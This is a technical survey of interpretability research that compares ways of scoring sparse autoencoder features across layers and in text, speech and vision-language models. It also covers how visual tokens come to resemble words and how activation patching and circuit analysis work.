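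A benchmark by Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, uses neither descriptions nor a judge. It consists of 5,000 pairs of stories, each pair about one subject but with opposite content, such as a supremely fast computer and a useless one. For each pair, they average every SAE feature's activation over each story, which gives two lists, $V_1$ and $V_2$. They then calculate

$$C = \max |V_1 - V_2|, \qquad D = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|,$$

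where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs. $C$ is large if some feature distinguishes the two stories, and $D$ is large if some feature responds unusually strongly to the subject. The final score is $C + D$ minus a quarter of a sparsity term, which is higher when more features are active.

### Why the depth profiles disagree

These methods don't agree on which layers of a text model are the most interpretable.

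| Study and score | Model | Pattern with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, simulation | Small Pythia model | SAE features' lead over other directions shrinks, and almost disappears in the final layer |
| Paulo and colleagues, detection and fuzzing | Gemma 2 9B | Low in the first few layers, then roughly constant |
| Paulo and colleagues, intervention | Gemma 2 9B | Higher in later layers |
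| Gulko and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Highest at layers 10 and 15 of the six tested |
| Liu and colleagues, input | Gemma-2-2B | Highest at layer 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, output | Gemma-2-2B | Highest at layer 24 with first descriptions, nearly level after revision |

The disagreement arises partly because input and output tests measure different things. A feature near the input is only a few layers from the tokens that activate it, while a feature near the output is only a few layers from the words it promotes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the later features in their study may be hard to describe from activating text partly because the features' effects on the output explain them better. One of these features fires inside parentheses and predicts the closing parenthesis, which is easy to understand once its effect is known. GPT-4 also had trouble with patterns that depend on the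 next or previous token.

Paulo and colleagues also amplified random directions, and the judge couldn't recognise their effects even in late layers. This suggests that being close to the output isn't enough to produce a high intervention score, and that the later layers of Gemma 2 9B contain particular directions with recognisable effects.

The conflict over the earliest layers is harder to explain, because both groups tested descriptions of the input. Paulo and colleagues found low scores there, while Liu and colleagues found their highest. The results may differ because Paulo and colleagues tested real passages from the feature's whole range of activations, whereas Liu and colleagues generated prompts from the description itself. Suppose a feature fires for both cats and engines, but its description mentions only cats. Prompts about cats will activate it and prompts about dogs won't, so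 the description gets a perfect input score. A detection test would include passages about engines and expose the omission. The models and SAEs also differ, so this is only a possible explanation.

Layer 0's lead may not hold generally. When Liu and colleagues ran their agent on Qwen3-1.7B, starting without strategies learned from earlier features, 90% of the prompts meant to activate a feature did so at layer 27, compared with 78% at layer 0 and 54% at layer 7. They tested 20 features per layer, so these percentages are rough, but they don't suggest a steady decline with depth.

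The effort put into a description also affects its score. The next table covers 50 Gemma-2-2B features per layer, with input scores calculated from the two shares that Liu and colleagues report.

| Layer | Input, first description | Input, after revision | Output, first description | Output, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
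| 12 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

With the first descriptions, the output score at layer 24 is twice that at layer 0. After the descriptions are revised, the difference is 0.02. The features are the same, so most of the original difference came from the quality of the first descriptions at each depth. Differences in score across layers may therefore depend as much on the describer as on the network when each feature is described only once.

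The agent revised its descriptions until they passed these same tests, which probably inflates the final scores. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, agreed with the original judge in 87.1% of cases on whether the output descriptions passed. This makes the choice of judge a smaller concern, but it doesn't correct the inflation.

CE-Bench's higher scores for the middle layers are weak evidence about typical features. Each of its two main terms depends only on the strongest response among about 16,000 features, so a layer could score well with one excellent feature and thousands of incomprehensible ones. It is also unclear how much activation size affects the scores. Gulko and colleagues apply a rescaling that should make the features comparable, but their one printed example of a contrastive score is 109. They also chose the weight of the sparsity term to match scores from a benchmark that does use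 a language model as judge. This raised the rank correlation between the two benchmarks from 0.55 to 0.71, but it makes their agreement less independent.

### Random baselines

A language model can find a plausible pattern in almost any collection of passages, so these scores need a baseline. For one baseline, Paulo and colleagues assigned descriptions to the wrong features. For the other, they replaced the trained SAE with one whose 131,072 directions were random. The table gives median scores for Gemma 2 9B.

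| | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Random SAE | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Trained SAE, 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Trained SAE, 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |

Random directions score barely above chance, so the judge doesn't score everything highly. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their features scored far higher than random directions, except near the end of the network. In the residual stream, the original coordinates did no better than random directions, as one would expect from Elhage and colleagues' rotation argument.

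A harder objection is that these baselines randomise the descriptions or the SAE but keep the trained language model. In a transformer with random weights, the residual stream still carries information about which token is at each position. An SAE trained on that network could learn easily described features for single words, so its detection scores might be high even though the network had learned nothing. This is plausible because part-of-speech probes are accurate on ELMo's untrained layers.

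A high score alone isn't evidence that training produced the feature, though the score was arguably meant to measure only whether a feature can be described. This problem is probably worst in the earliest layers, where features for individual tokens need the least computation. Intervention scores are less vulnerable to it, because an untrained network has no meaningful output for a feature to influence.

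### Text and sound in one network

The depth profiles above come only from text models. To compare text with speech without also comparing different networks, researchers need a single model that processes both. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) uses CosyVoice3, a text-to-speech model. Its central component is a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which receives text tokens and then generates 25 speech tokens for every second of sound. Both kinds of token pass through the same layers.

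They trained SAEs with 16,384 features on several layers and classified each feature by its 20 strongest activations. A feature counts as audio if at least 80% of these are at speech tokens, as text if at most 20% are, and as mixed otherwise. The text share at layer 20 in the next table was calculated by subtraction.

| Layer | Text features | Audio features | Mixed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 45.1% | 42.6% |
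| 20 | 21.6% | 74.3% | 4.1% |
| 23 (final) | 83.1% | 14.3% | 2.6% |

Mixed features remain common until layer 14, and audio features dominate layers 16 to 20. This reverses the usual picture, in which perception comes first and language later, but it makes sense because the model has to convert text into sound.

Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the final layer returns to a format related to text vocabulary, which would be surprising in a model that has to output speech tokens. They also note that the sequences recorded at this layer were much shorter and consisted mostly of text positions, so the sudden change may come from the data they collected.

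The large share of mixed features at layer 0 also calls for caution. Koriagin and colleagues say that many of these features look polysemantic, so they may respond to a text pattern and an unrelated sound. Some do connect the modalities, such as one for the word "middle" in both written and spoken form.

Gemini 3.0 Pro described each feature from its five strongest activations, then rated how well other evidence fitted the description. For text, the evidence was a passage with the active token marked, and for audio it was a one-second clip centred on the active speech token. Mixed features had both kinds of evidence.

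| Features | AUROC at layer 20 | Range across the scored layers |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Audio | 0.653 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Mixed | 0.558 | 0.53–0.69 |

The layer 20 scores come from 668 features of each type. All of these features come from the same layer and SAE, so neither depth nor architecture can explain the gap. This seems to be the best support so far for the language account.

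### Features or judge?

However, the text evidence is clearer than the audio evidence. The marker identifies the exact text token that matters, but an audio clip contains about 25 speech tokens, and the judge is told only that the relevant moment is near the middle, so it has to work out which sound is meant. This resembles the difference between fuzzing and detection, and it would produce a gap in scores even if the text and audio features were equally consistent.

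Text descriptions are also easier to check. Most of the text features respond to a single token, word or punctuation mark, or to a short string of tokens. One fires on the word "British" in descriptions of a speaker's accent, and the judge only has to look for that word. For an audio feature, the judge has to describe a sound in words and later recognise it in another voice. The high text score may therefore partly reflect how simple the text features are, just as image units can score well because they respond to plain colours.

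Using Gemini both to write the descriptions and to score them adds another problem, which Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge. If Gemini consistently misidentifies a sound, it may write a wrong description and later accept clips that match the same mistake. This would inflate the scores, perhaps by different amounts for text and audio. The researchers call for human judges and a different scoring model.

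However, the audio features for the consonant /k/ and the spoken sequence "ing" both got perfect scores. They were chosen as representative examples, and each score rests on at most 15 activating clips, but they show that a short clip can be enough for the judge when the sound is distinctive.

Koriagin and colleagues also tested the features without Gemini, by training probes to distinguish neutral speech from laughter, emotional speech and various accents. With the whole residual stream vector, the probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 from layer 8 onwards. The team then repeated the test with only the SAE feature with the largest weight in the probe. For laughter, this single feature reached 0.929 at layer 16 but only 0.695 at layer 20, where the full vector still gave 1.000. At layer 20, which is the layer with the headline scores, the information about laughter was therefore still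 present but seems to have been spread over several features. This suggests that some audio features may really be less clear, at least at that depth.

Even this evidence is flawed, because the neutral speech came from one dataset and the laughter, emotional and accented speech from others, so the probes may have detected differences in recording conditions. The feature with the largest weight also isn't necessarily the best one to use alone.

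The SAE may also contribute to the gap. At layer 20, it explained 8 percentage points less of the variation in activations at speech tokens than at text tokens. An audio feature could therefore be unclear because the SAE separated the sounds poorly, even if the network represents them well.

Individual audio features can still have clear effects when the average score is low. Amplifying one layer 20 feature raised the estimated probability of laughter in the generated speech from 0.015 to 0.791. Pushing another in one direction raised the estimated probability of a male voice from 0.629 to 0.944, and pushing it in the opposite direction lowered the probability to 0.063. A third feature controlled how fast the voice spoke. The researchers picked these features from a set of candidates by testing their effects, so the examples don't represent audio features in general.

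CosyVoice3 therefore offers good evidence that text features are easier for this judge to describe and check, but not that they are inherently clearer. A fairer comparison could remove the marker from the text passages or identify the exact moment in the audio, then measure how much of the gap remains.

### Scores for image features

The DreamSim and coverage scores for image models aren't comparable with these figures, because neither tests written descriptions. MAIA, an agent, is closer to the text methods, and Bau Lab describes it as extending Bills and colleagues' approach to more than one modality. Paulo and colleagues mention agents of this kind that run repeated experiments to improve their descriptions of neurons in vision models.

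Images pose a similar problem to audio clips. A photograph contains many objects, colours and textures, and without a heatmap the judge doesn't know which of them activated the feature. Colin and colleagues gave their human participants heatmaps for this reason, so an automated test without heatmaps would be harder than the human one.

Scores based on written descriptions may also favour some layers over others. They could be lower in the middle layers, where some of the features Kim and colleagues found are hard to name, even if those features fire as consistently as others. An intruder test would suit these features better because the judge would only have to notice that one picture doesn't belong.

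## When image tokens become readable inside a language model

Image features are hard to score partly because someone has to put them into words first. Researchers can avoid this step with an adapter model, because its image patches pass through layers that already process words. They can take the vector for a patch at any of these layers and check which words it resembles. They disagree about where the resemblance begins. Depending on the method and the model, they have found it starting in the late layers, starting at the first layer, present in every layer, or absent from all of them.

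### From patch to visual token

Suppose a patch from a photograph of a dog has passed through CLIP and the adapter in the model of Venhoff and colleagues and entered Gemma as a visual token. Training changed only the adapter, and its only goal was to make the language model predict the right text. If $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of the target text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \text{image}).$$

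This loss does not require the visual token to resemble the word "dog". The adapter only has to produce vectors from which later positions can extract the necessary information through attention. If visual tokens do resemble words, that is a finding about the model rather than a result of its design.

### Text features that fit late

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the logit lens to image positions. In late layers, it decoded patches that contained an object into words for that object. But the logit lens favours late layers, and Venhoff and colleagues argue that it therefore misses what happens where images and language first meet.

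They used SAEs instead, one for each layer, which other researchers had trained on Gemma-2-2B's text activations. Because the language model stayed frozen, these SAEs still described the features it uses for text. For $N$ visual tokens $V_l^i$ at layer $l$, they calculated the average reconstruction error and the share of features that were active:

$$E_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert V_l^i - \mathrm{SAE}_l(V_l^i)\rVert_2^2, \qquad S_l = \frac{1}{d_{\text{sae}}}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert c_l(V_l^i)\rVert_0$$

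Here $c_l$ is the list of feature strengths, $\lVert\cdot\rVert_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $d_{\text{sae}}$ is the number of features. If 82 of 16,384 features are active on average, $S_l$ is 0.005. Visual tokens that fit the text features should have low error and few active features, as text does. For comparison, Venhoff and colleagues computed both measures on text-only versions of the same 5,000 examples, which gave the model the answer in writing instead of the picture.

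They also checked whether the active features matched what the images showed. For each of 1,000 images, they discarded features that fired too often, took the three strongest remaining features across all visual tokens, and asked GPT-4o whether any of those features' descriptions strongly matched something in the picture.

All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, a relative depth of 0.68. The error and the number of active features fell, while the share of images with a matching description rose steeply. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that visual tokens are misaligned with the language model's early layers.

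An informal report by Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, which they describe as work in progress, shows this change in individual features. They applied text SAEs for an older Gemma model to a version of LLaVA built on that model, and looked for features shared by many photographs of the same thing. In a set of 100 dolphin photographs, the most common feature at layer 0 appeared for 30, and its description was about cooking recipes and server deployment. At layer 10, a feature for underwater animals and marine research appeared for 88.

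At layer 12, 89 out of 100 photographs of clouds activated a feature described as being about cloud computing. The visual tokens may have come to resemble the word "cloud", including its computing meaning. Chen and colleagues found useful features by about the middle of the network, somewhat earlier than layer 18 of 26, but their training had also adapted the language model to images.

### Images made from word vectors

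Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, worked in the opposite direction. Instead of looking for words that match an image, they built an image to match a word. They did this at seven of the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B:

1. They gave the model a word such as "Jupiter", averaged its activations over the word's tokens, and subtracted the average for 100 other words.
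2. They gave it a plain grey image, took the patch vectors at the same layer, and combined them into one vector after subtracting the average patch vector for grey.
3. They adjusted the image for 600 steps to increase the cosine similarity between the two vectors, which measures how closely their directions agree.
4. They showed the finished image to GPT-5 and asked what was in it.

The last step is essential because optimisation can produce patterns that affect one model but no others. To make such patterns less likely, Wybitul and colleagues built each image as the sum of 23 components, from 8 × 8 to 448 × 448 pixels, and added random shifts and noise during training.

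The test covered over 100 concepts. GPT-5 gave one-word answers to two versions of the question, one of which named the category ("What animal is in the image?"). The table gives recognition rates for layer 1.

| Category | Concepts | With category hint | Without hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10 | Over 50% | About 45% |
| Seasons | 4 | About 70% | Almost none |
| Activities | 10 | About 50% | About 15% |
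| Celebrations | 6 | About 30% | Almost none |
| Famous people, nationalities, tasks for a language model | 25 | Almost none | Almost none |

The result for animals is strong, because GPT-5 had hundreds of possible answers and did almost as well without the hint. The result for seasons is much weaker, because it covers only four concepts and a random guess among the seasons is right a quarter of the time.

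Some of the images contained the written name of the concept rather than a picture of it. Wybitul and colleagues did not count these images, but they say that successes for objects and cities without the hint often involved writing. These cases still link an image to a word, but they are closer to reading than to recognising an object.

A recognisable image shows that the word vector and the image vectors share something at that layer. They may still share something when the optimisation fails, because it may not have found a good image. Wybitul and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as a lower bound.

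This matters for layers 15 and 20, where recognition fell to almost zero in nearly every category. Recognition partly recovered at layers 25 and 30, rising for animals to roughly 15–25% with the hint and 35–40% without it. The hint makes the question easier and should not lower the rate, so the figures for ten animals are probably quite noisy.

The drop may come from the way the method combines patches. It uses a weighted average,

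$$\mathrm{rep}_\ell(I) = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i - b_\ell), \qquad \alpha_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{s_i + \log g_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where $p_i$ is a patch vector, $b_\ell$ is the average for grey, $s_i$ is the patch's similarity to the word, and $g_i$ favours the centre of the image. At layers 1, 5 and 30, $\tau$ was 0.005, so a patch whose similarity was 0.1 higher than another's got about 500 million times the weight ($e^{20}$). At layers 10 to 25, $\tau$ was 0.5, and the same patch got only 1.2 times the weight. The method therefore focused on the best patches at some layers and came closer to a plain average at others. Wybitul and colleagues found that the drop persisted with a plain average throughout, but at layers 15 and 20 this was not a large change.

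A test with real photographs supports the same conclusion. It compared the vectors for "apple" and "orange" with 100 photographs of each fruit and 100 images of white noise. Early and late layers matched each word to the right fruit. In roughly layers 15 to 22, averaging over patches made both words more similar to the noise than to either fruit, but the single best patch still distinguished apples from oranges, so individual patches still held the information. Averaging can't fully explain the drop, since layer 10 used the same $\tau$ and did much better. InternVL 3 8B, which was tested only on animals, didn't show the drop.

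### Comparing visual tokens with words in context

The vector for a word changes as it passes through a language model. By the middle layers, the vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" carries information about the tower as well as the word. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *LATENTLENS* that visual tokens are better compared with these context-dependent vectors than with the fixed vectors in the input or output matrix.

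LatentLens runs about three million short image descriptions through each language model and stores word vectors from eight layers. For a visual token at any layer, it finds the five stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which can come from a different layer than the token. GPT-5 then receives the image with the token's patch and its neighbours in a red box. The token counts as interpretable if GPT-5 judges that at least one of the five matching words describes the region, an idea related to it, or something elsewhere in the picture. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84.4% of 1,020 cases.

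Krojer and colleagues tested 15 models. Six already existed, and they built the other nine by joining three frozen language models to three frozen image encoders. On average across models and layers, 68% of visual tokens were interpretable with LatentLens, 32% by comparing the tokens with the input matrix, and 24% with the logit lens.

With the logit lens, fewer than 25% of tokens were interpretable in the early layers of the nine models, and often many more were in later layers. With LatentLens, the share was mostly 60–85% throughout. The tuned lens, which adds a correction for each layer, scored about the same as the logit lens or lower, so the low early scores weren't simply due to the lack of that correction.

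The 68% needs a baseline, because GPT-5 could choose from five words and accept a loose connection. Krojer and colleagues' results show that it didn't accept everything. In one of their models, only about 12% of tokens counted as interpretable after 100 training steps, compared with about 72% once the adapter was fully trained.

In the other experiment, the researchers trained the adapter only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of the image. About 38% of tokens still counted as interpretable, mostly because of a few generic words such as "upper" and "background". A fairly high score can therefore come from words that reveal almost nothing about a particular patch. The gap between 38% and 72% is better evidence that captioning makes visual tokens resemble specific words.

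This resemblance doesn't depend on a complicated adapter. Replacing the three-layer adapter with a single matrix changed the score by only 0.2 percentage points. DINOv2, which was trained without captions, also produced interpretable tokens, so the image encoder doesn't need to be trained on language. Retraining with a different random seed preserved only about half of the five nearest words, although the new ones usually had similar meanings.

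The most surprising result was that visual tokens at the input of the language model were usually closest to text vectors from layers 8 to 16, rather than from the first layers. With OLMo-7B and the SigLIP encoder, for example, most of the nearest vectors came from layer 8. The eight stored layers are far apart, so these positions are approximate.

Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the image encoder. A word enters the language model with no information about its context, whereas an image patch has already passed through about 24 layers that combined it with the rest of the picture. The visual tokens then changed little in the frozen models. Their cosine similarity to their input vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4.

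The six existing models had a similar jump to later text layers, but their overall scores varied widely. Molmo-7B-D reached 86%, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B reached 55–62%, and two larger models, LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, reached only 33–35%. "Readable at every layer" therefore describes the nine frozen models well but is less accurate for some models that people use. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the words they found affect what a model does.

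### A model that never converges

Venhoff and colleagues studied a single language model, so *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated their measurements on three. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, visual tokens again fit the text SAEs only in late layers. They never did in Llama 3.1 8B, where the reconstruction error and the number of active features stayed high throughout the network and the feature descriptions rarely matched the images.

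Kravets and colleagues then trained new adapters with an added loss that penalises visual tokens for fitting the text SAEs poorly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M}\lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l\rVert_2^2$$

Here $e^l$ stands for the visual tokens at layer $l$, and $M$ contains the first five layers of the language model. With this loss, the tokens fitted from the first layer in all three models. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the average share of images with a matching feature description roughly tripled. A differently trained adapter can therefore remove late alignment in Gemma, even when both networks are frozen.

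Making the visual tokens fit the text features had mixed effects on accuracy on the GQA questions. With DINOv2 as the encoder, accuracy fell slightly in Gemma-2-2B, from 43.5% to 42.1%, but rose in Llama from 41.0% to 51.6%. With CLIP and Gemma-2-9B, it fell from 49.6% to 44.2%. A model can evidently answer questions about images even when its visual tokens fit the text features poorly.

Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the text features affected the output. They added the text feature for a different object to the patches that covered an object, then asked the model to describe the picture. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, the model named the new object and invented no other details in 59 of 100 images, compared with 3 of 100 when the adapter was trained without the extra loss. This is good evidence that text features can control how the model describes a patch once the adapter has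 been trained to fit them.

A feature can describe an image correctly but activate on the wrong patch. For features that named an object in the picture, Kravets and colleagues checked whether the token with the strongest activation lay inside that object's bounding box. In Gemma-2-2B, that token was inside the box 93% of the time with DINOv2 but only 20% with CLIP. Venhoff and colleagues' description test wouldn't detect this error, because a match anywhere in the image counts.

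### How far the results fit together

The studies used different models, but they also compared visual tokens with different things.

| Study | Comparison | Test | Where visual tokens pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neo and colleagues | Output matrix | Nearest words name the object | Late layers |
| Venhoff and colleagues | Text SAE at the same layer | Low error, few active features, matching descriptions | From about layer 18 of 26 |
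| Wybitul and colleagues | Centred word vectors at the same layer | Image built to match is recognisable | From layer 1, with a drop in the middle |
| Krojer and colleagues | Words in context, from any of eight layers | One of five nearest words fits | All layers |
| Kravets and colleagues | Text SAE at the same layer | Same as Venhoff and colleagues | Late in Gemma, never in Llama 3.1 8B |

None of these teams ran all the tests on one model, so any explanation that reconciles their results is an inference. Krojer and colleagues' finding about text layers suggests one. If visual tokens resemble middle-layer text from the start, an SAE trained on layer 1 text should fit them badly at layer 1. The fit should improve in the middle layers, whose text the visual tokens already resemble.

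This accounts for only part of the delay. In a 32-layer model, layers 8 to 16 are at relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.5, but Venhoff and colleagues' measures converged at 0.68. Applying a middle-layer text SAE to visual tokens from the first layer would be a direct test.

Centring may explain more. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted the average word vector and the grey-image vector before comparing directions, while the reconstruction error includes everything that visual tokens have in common. To see how much this can matter, suppose the word vectors are $(10, 0, 1)$ for "dog" and $(10, 0, -1)$ for "car", and a patch showing a dog is $(0, 30, 1)$. All words share the 10, all patches share the 30, and only the last number depends on the object.

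- An SAE trained on these words has never seen anything along the second dimension. It can't rebuild the 30, so the squared error is at least 900.
- The patch's cosine similarity is 0.003 with "dog" and −0.003 with "car". Both are tiny, but a method that ranks the words still chooses "dog".
- Subtracting the 10 from the words and the 30 from the patch leaves $(0, 0, 1)$ for both the patch and "dog", with a similarity of 1.

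The same visual token therefore looks completely misaligned, weakly aligned or perfectly aligned, depending on the method. Real tokens are less extreme. In some of Krojer and colleagues' models, the similarity between a visual token and its nearest word at layer 16 clustered around 0.15–0.2 and 0.35–0.4.

The length of the vectors also affects the error. Krojer and colleagues found that visual tokens were often 10 to 100 times as long as text tokens. If an SAE's reconstruction misses by 10% of a vector's length, the squared error is 4 for a text vector of length 20 and 10,000 for a visual token of length 1,000. Cosine similarity avoids this problem because it ignores length. A long vector may also push many SAE features above zero, which would make the tokens seem less sparse.

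Length could explain why some visual tokens never converge. Each transformer layer rescales its input before computing an update, so a longer vector doesn't get a larger update. An update of length 10 at right angles to a text vector of length 20 turns it by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a visual token of length 1,000 by only 0.6 degrees. Very long tokens would therefore pass through the network almost unchanged and never reach the format of late-layer text.

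The results for Llama fit this explanation. When Krojer and colleagues joined the closely related Llama 3 8B to DINOv2, the visual token vectors were very long. On average, only 7.2% of them were interpretable with the logit lens, compared with 77.4% with LatentLens. The visual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B may therefore resemble words even though Kravets and colleagues found no convergence there. But length can't be the whole explanation. DINOv2 produced the longest tokens with every language model, yet with Qwen2-7B many more of them were still readable with the logit lens in later layers.

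An adapter can reduce the added loss, a squared error, by shortening its token vectors as well as by moving them towards text features. Kravets and colleagues used the same steering strength with and without the loss, so shorter tokens would also be easier to steer, and some of the gap between 59 and 3 successes may come from length. To separate the two effects, researchers could rescale the ordinary adapter's visual tokens to the length of text tokens and repeat both tests.

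The late rise in matching feature descriptions is the hardest result to dismiss, because it depends on what the features mean rather than on the size of an error. Unusually long tokens could still distort this result, since the test uses only the three strongest features in the image. If those tokens aren't typical, the test could miss many ordinary patches that already resemble words.

On balance, the evidence suggests that visual tokens resemble text vectors early, but only partly. From the first layer, a visual token's direction often indicates what its image patch shows, and is similar enough to the directions of related text vectors that ranking them by similarity finds suitable words. But the whole vector may differ greatly from any text vector at the same layer, and in some models this difference persists through the final layer.

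### Neurons that turn images into words

Even if visual tokens already resemble words at the input, the model still has to convert their content into a form that the output matrix can use. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann and colleagues (2023) studied a language model that was trained only on text and received images through a trained linear map. The map's outputs did not decode into words for the image, but MLP neurons deeper in the transformer responded to particular visual content and added related words to the residual stream. Unlike the multimodal neurons in CLIP, these neurons were in a network trained without images.

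This seems to conflict with LatentLens, but both results could be correct. A neuron might detect a direction that visual tokens share with middle-layer text, then add the direction that the output matrix associates with the word. LatentLens could read the token before this step, and the logit lens only after it. This is again an inference, since the two studies used different models.

### A shared hub in the middle layers

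*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2025) proposes that language models place inputs with similar meanings close together in their middle layers, whatever the language or modality. A photograph of a dog, the word "dog" and the French word "chien" would then have similar representations there, even though they enter the network in different forms.

The nearest text vectors in Krojer and colleagues' study fit this idea, since they mostly came from the middle layers. But the visual tokens were already close to those vectors at the input, so the model's layers didn't have to bring them to the hub. Wybitul and colleagues' results for Gemma 3 fit less well, because their images became unrecognisable in the layers where a hub should make the match easiest. Given the doubts about how they combined patches, this is weak evidence against a hub. Even if image and text vectors are similar, the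 model may process them with different circuits.

Researchers can also look for shared representations by training one SAE on image and text tokens together. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (Liao, Yang and Wei, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an adapter model. At layer 15, a score for how consistently each feature responds to one concept averaged 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images. A feature for a park bench, for example, might also fire on the grass around it.

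The gap resembles the one between text and audio features in CosyVoice3. It favours the language account because both scores come from the same layer and SAE. However, similarity between image regions and similarity between passages may not be on the same scale. Liao and colleagues also showed that the training method matters. They grouped neighbouring patches that attended to each other and trained each feature to cover a whole group. At layer 15, this raised the average overlap between features and groups from 0.516 to 0.594, although the training directly encouraged this overlap.

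### Models that learn from both kinds of token

Adapter models can't show what happens when a network learns from images and text together from the start. Qwen2-VL is a little closer to that case because some stages of its training also updated the language model. At the input, its visual tokens were most similar to text representations from layer 4, and from layer 1 onwards they mostly resembled text representations at the same layer. They also changed far more than in the frozen models; their similarity to the input vectors fell from 0.96 to 0.10. Joint training may therefore teach the layers to transform visual tokens much as they transform words.

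Chameleon, which is trained on text and image tokens in one sequence, is a better test. But the probes and interventions described earlier don't show when one of its image tokens starts to resemble the word for what it depicts. A probe can perfectly separate two groups of vectors whether or not they share any meaning.

Wybitul and colleagues suggest applying their image-building method to Chameleon. LatentLens could also work, since it needs only text vectors from the same model. The text SAEs that Venhoff and colleagues used would be harder to interpret in Chameleon, because images helped shape its text features during training. Even if its image tokens fit those features well, the images may not have been translated into a purely linguistic format.

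## What happens when layers or pathways are changed

An image token can resemble the right word at some layer without affecting the model's answer. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations and looking at the output. They may replace a single vector, a set of attention heads and neurons, or a whole layer.

### Activation patching

Activation patching overwrites some of a network's activations with ones saved from a run on a different input. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list its other names, which include causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

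1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the vector at one layer and position with the saved one.

If the prediction moves towards "Paris", the saved vector contained enough information to change the answer. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

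Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, measure the effect on a scale from 0 to 1. Their model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for the landmark's name lowers this to 0.001. They then restore some of the original activations and calculate

$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

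If restoring one layer raised the probability to 0.47, the effect would be $0.469/0.922 = 0.51$.

Patching can contradict a probe because the information may be in a place where the model can no longer use it. A probe on the last layer's output could probably recognise the Eiffel Tower from the vector at "Tower", since the residual stream carries the name up from the input. But the model predicts the next word from the vector at "in", and no attention layer remains to move anything there from "Tower", so patching "Tower" at that point has no effect on the next word. Patching can also have an effect where a linear probe finds nothing, because a patch moves the whole vector, including information that the probe can't read.

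A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. *PatchLens* takes it to mean that the relevant information was elsewhere, but several layers or positions may hold the same information, and replacing one leaves the others in place. The result also depends on what replaces the original activations. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists zeros, averages, random values and activations from another input as options. Zeros can put a network into a state that never occurs in normal use, so some of the damage may come from that state rather than from the missing information.

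### Separate circuits for text and images

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) used patching to test whether a model solves a problem the same way when the problem is presented as text and as an image. They studied three adapter models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, on five tasks: counting, arithmetic, finding the colour of an object from its position, recalling facts and judging sentiment. For counting, the model received either a list such as "car flower banana" or a picture of those objects, followed by the same question.

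A circuit is a small set of components that can do most of the work on a task. Here a component was one attention head or MLP neuron at one position. There were too many to patch individually, so Nikankin and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. If $a_u$ is a component's activation on a prompt and $a'_u$ is its activation on a similar prompt with a different answer, the estimated effect is

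$$E_u = \left|(a'_u - a_u)\; g_u\right|,$$

where $g_u$ is the average gradient of the difference between the two answers' scores, taken at five inputs between the two prompts. An activation that changes from 2 to 5 with an average gradient of −0.4 has an estimated effect of 1.2.

They kept the components with the largest effects, which form the circuit, and patched all the others with activations from the second prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is the share of the full model's score gap between the right and wrong answers that it keeps, measured from the gap when every component is patched. If the right answer scores 6 points above the wrong one in the full model, 4.5 points above in the circuit, and 4 points below with every component patched, the circuit's faithfulness is $(4.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.85$. For each task and modality, they chose the smallest circuit with faithfulness above 0.8.

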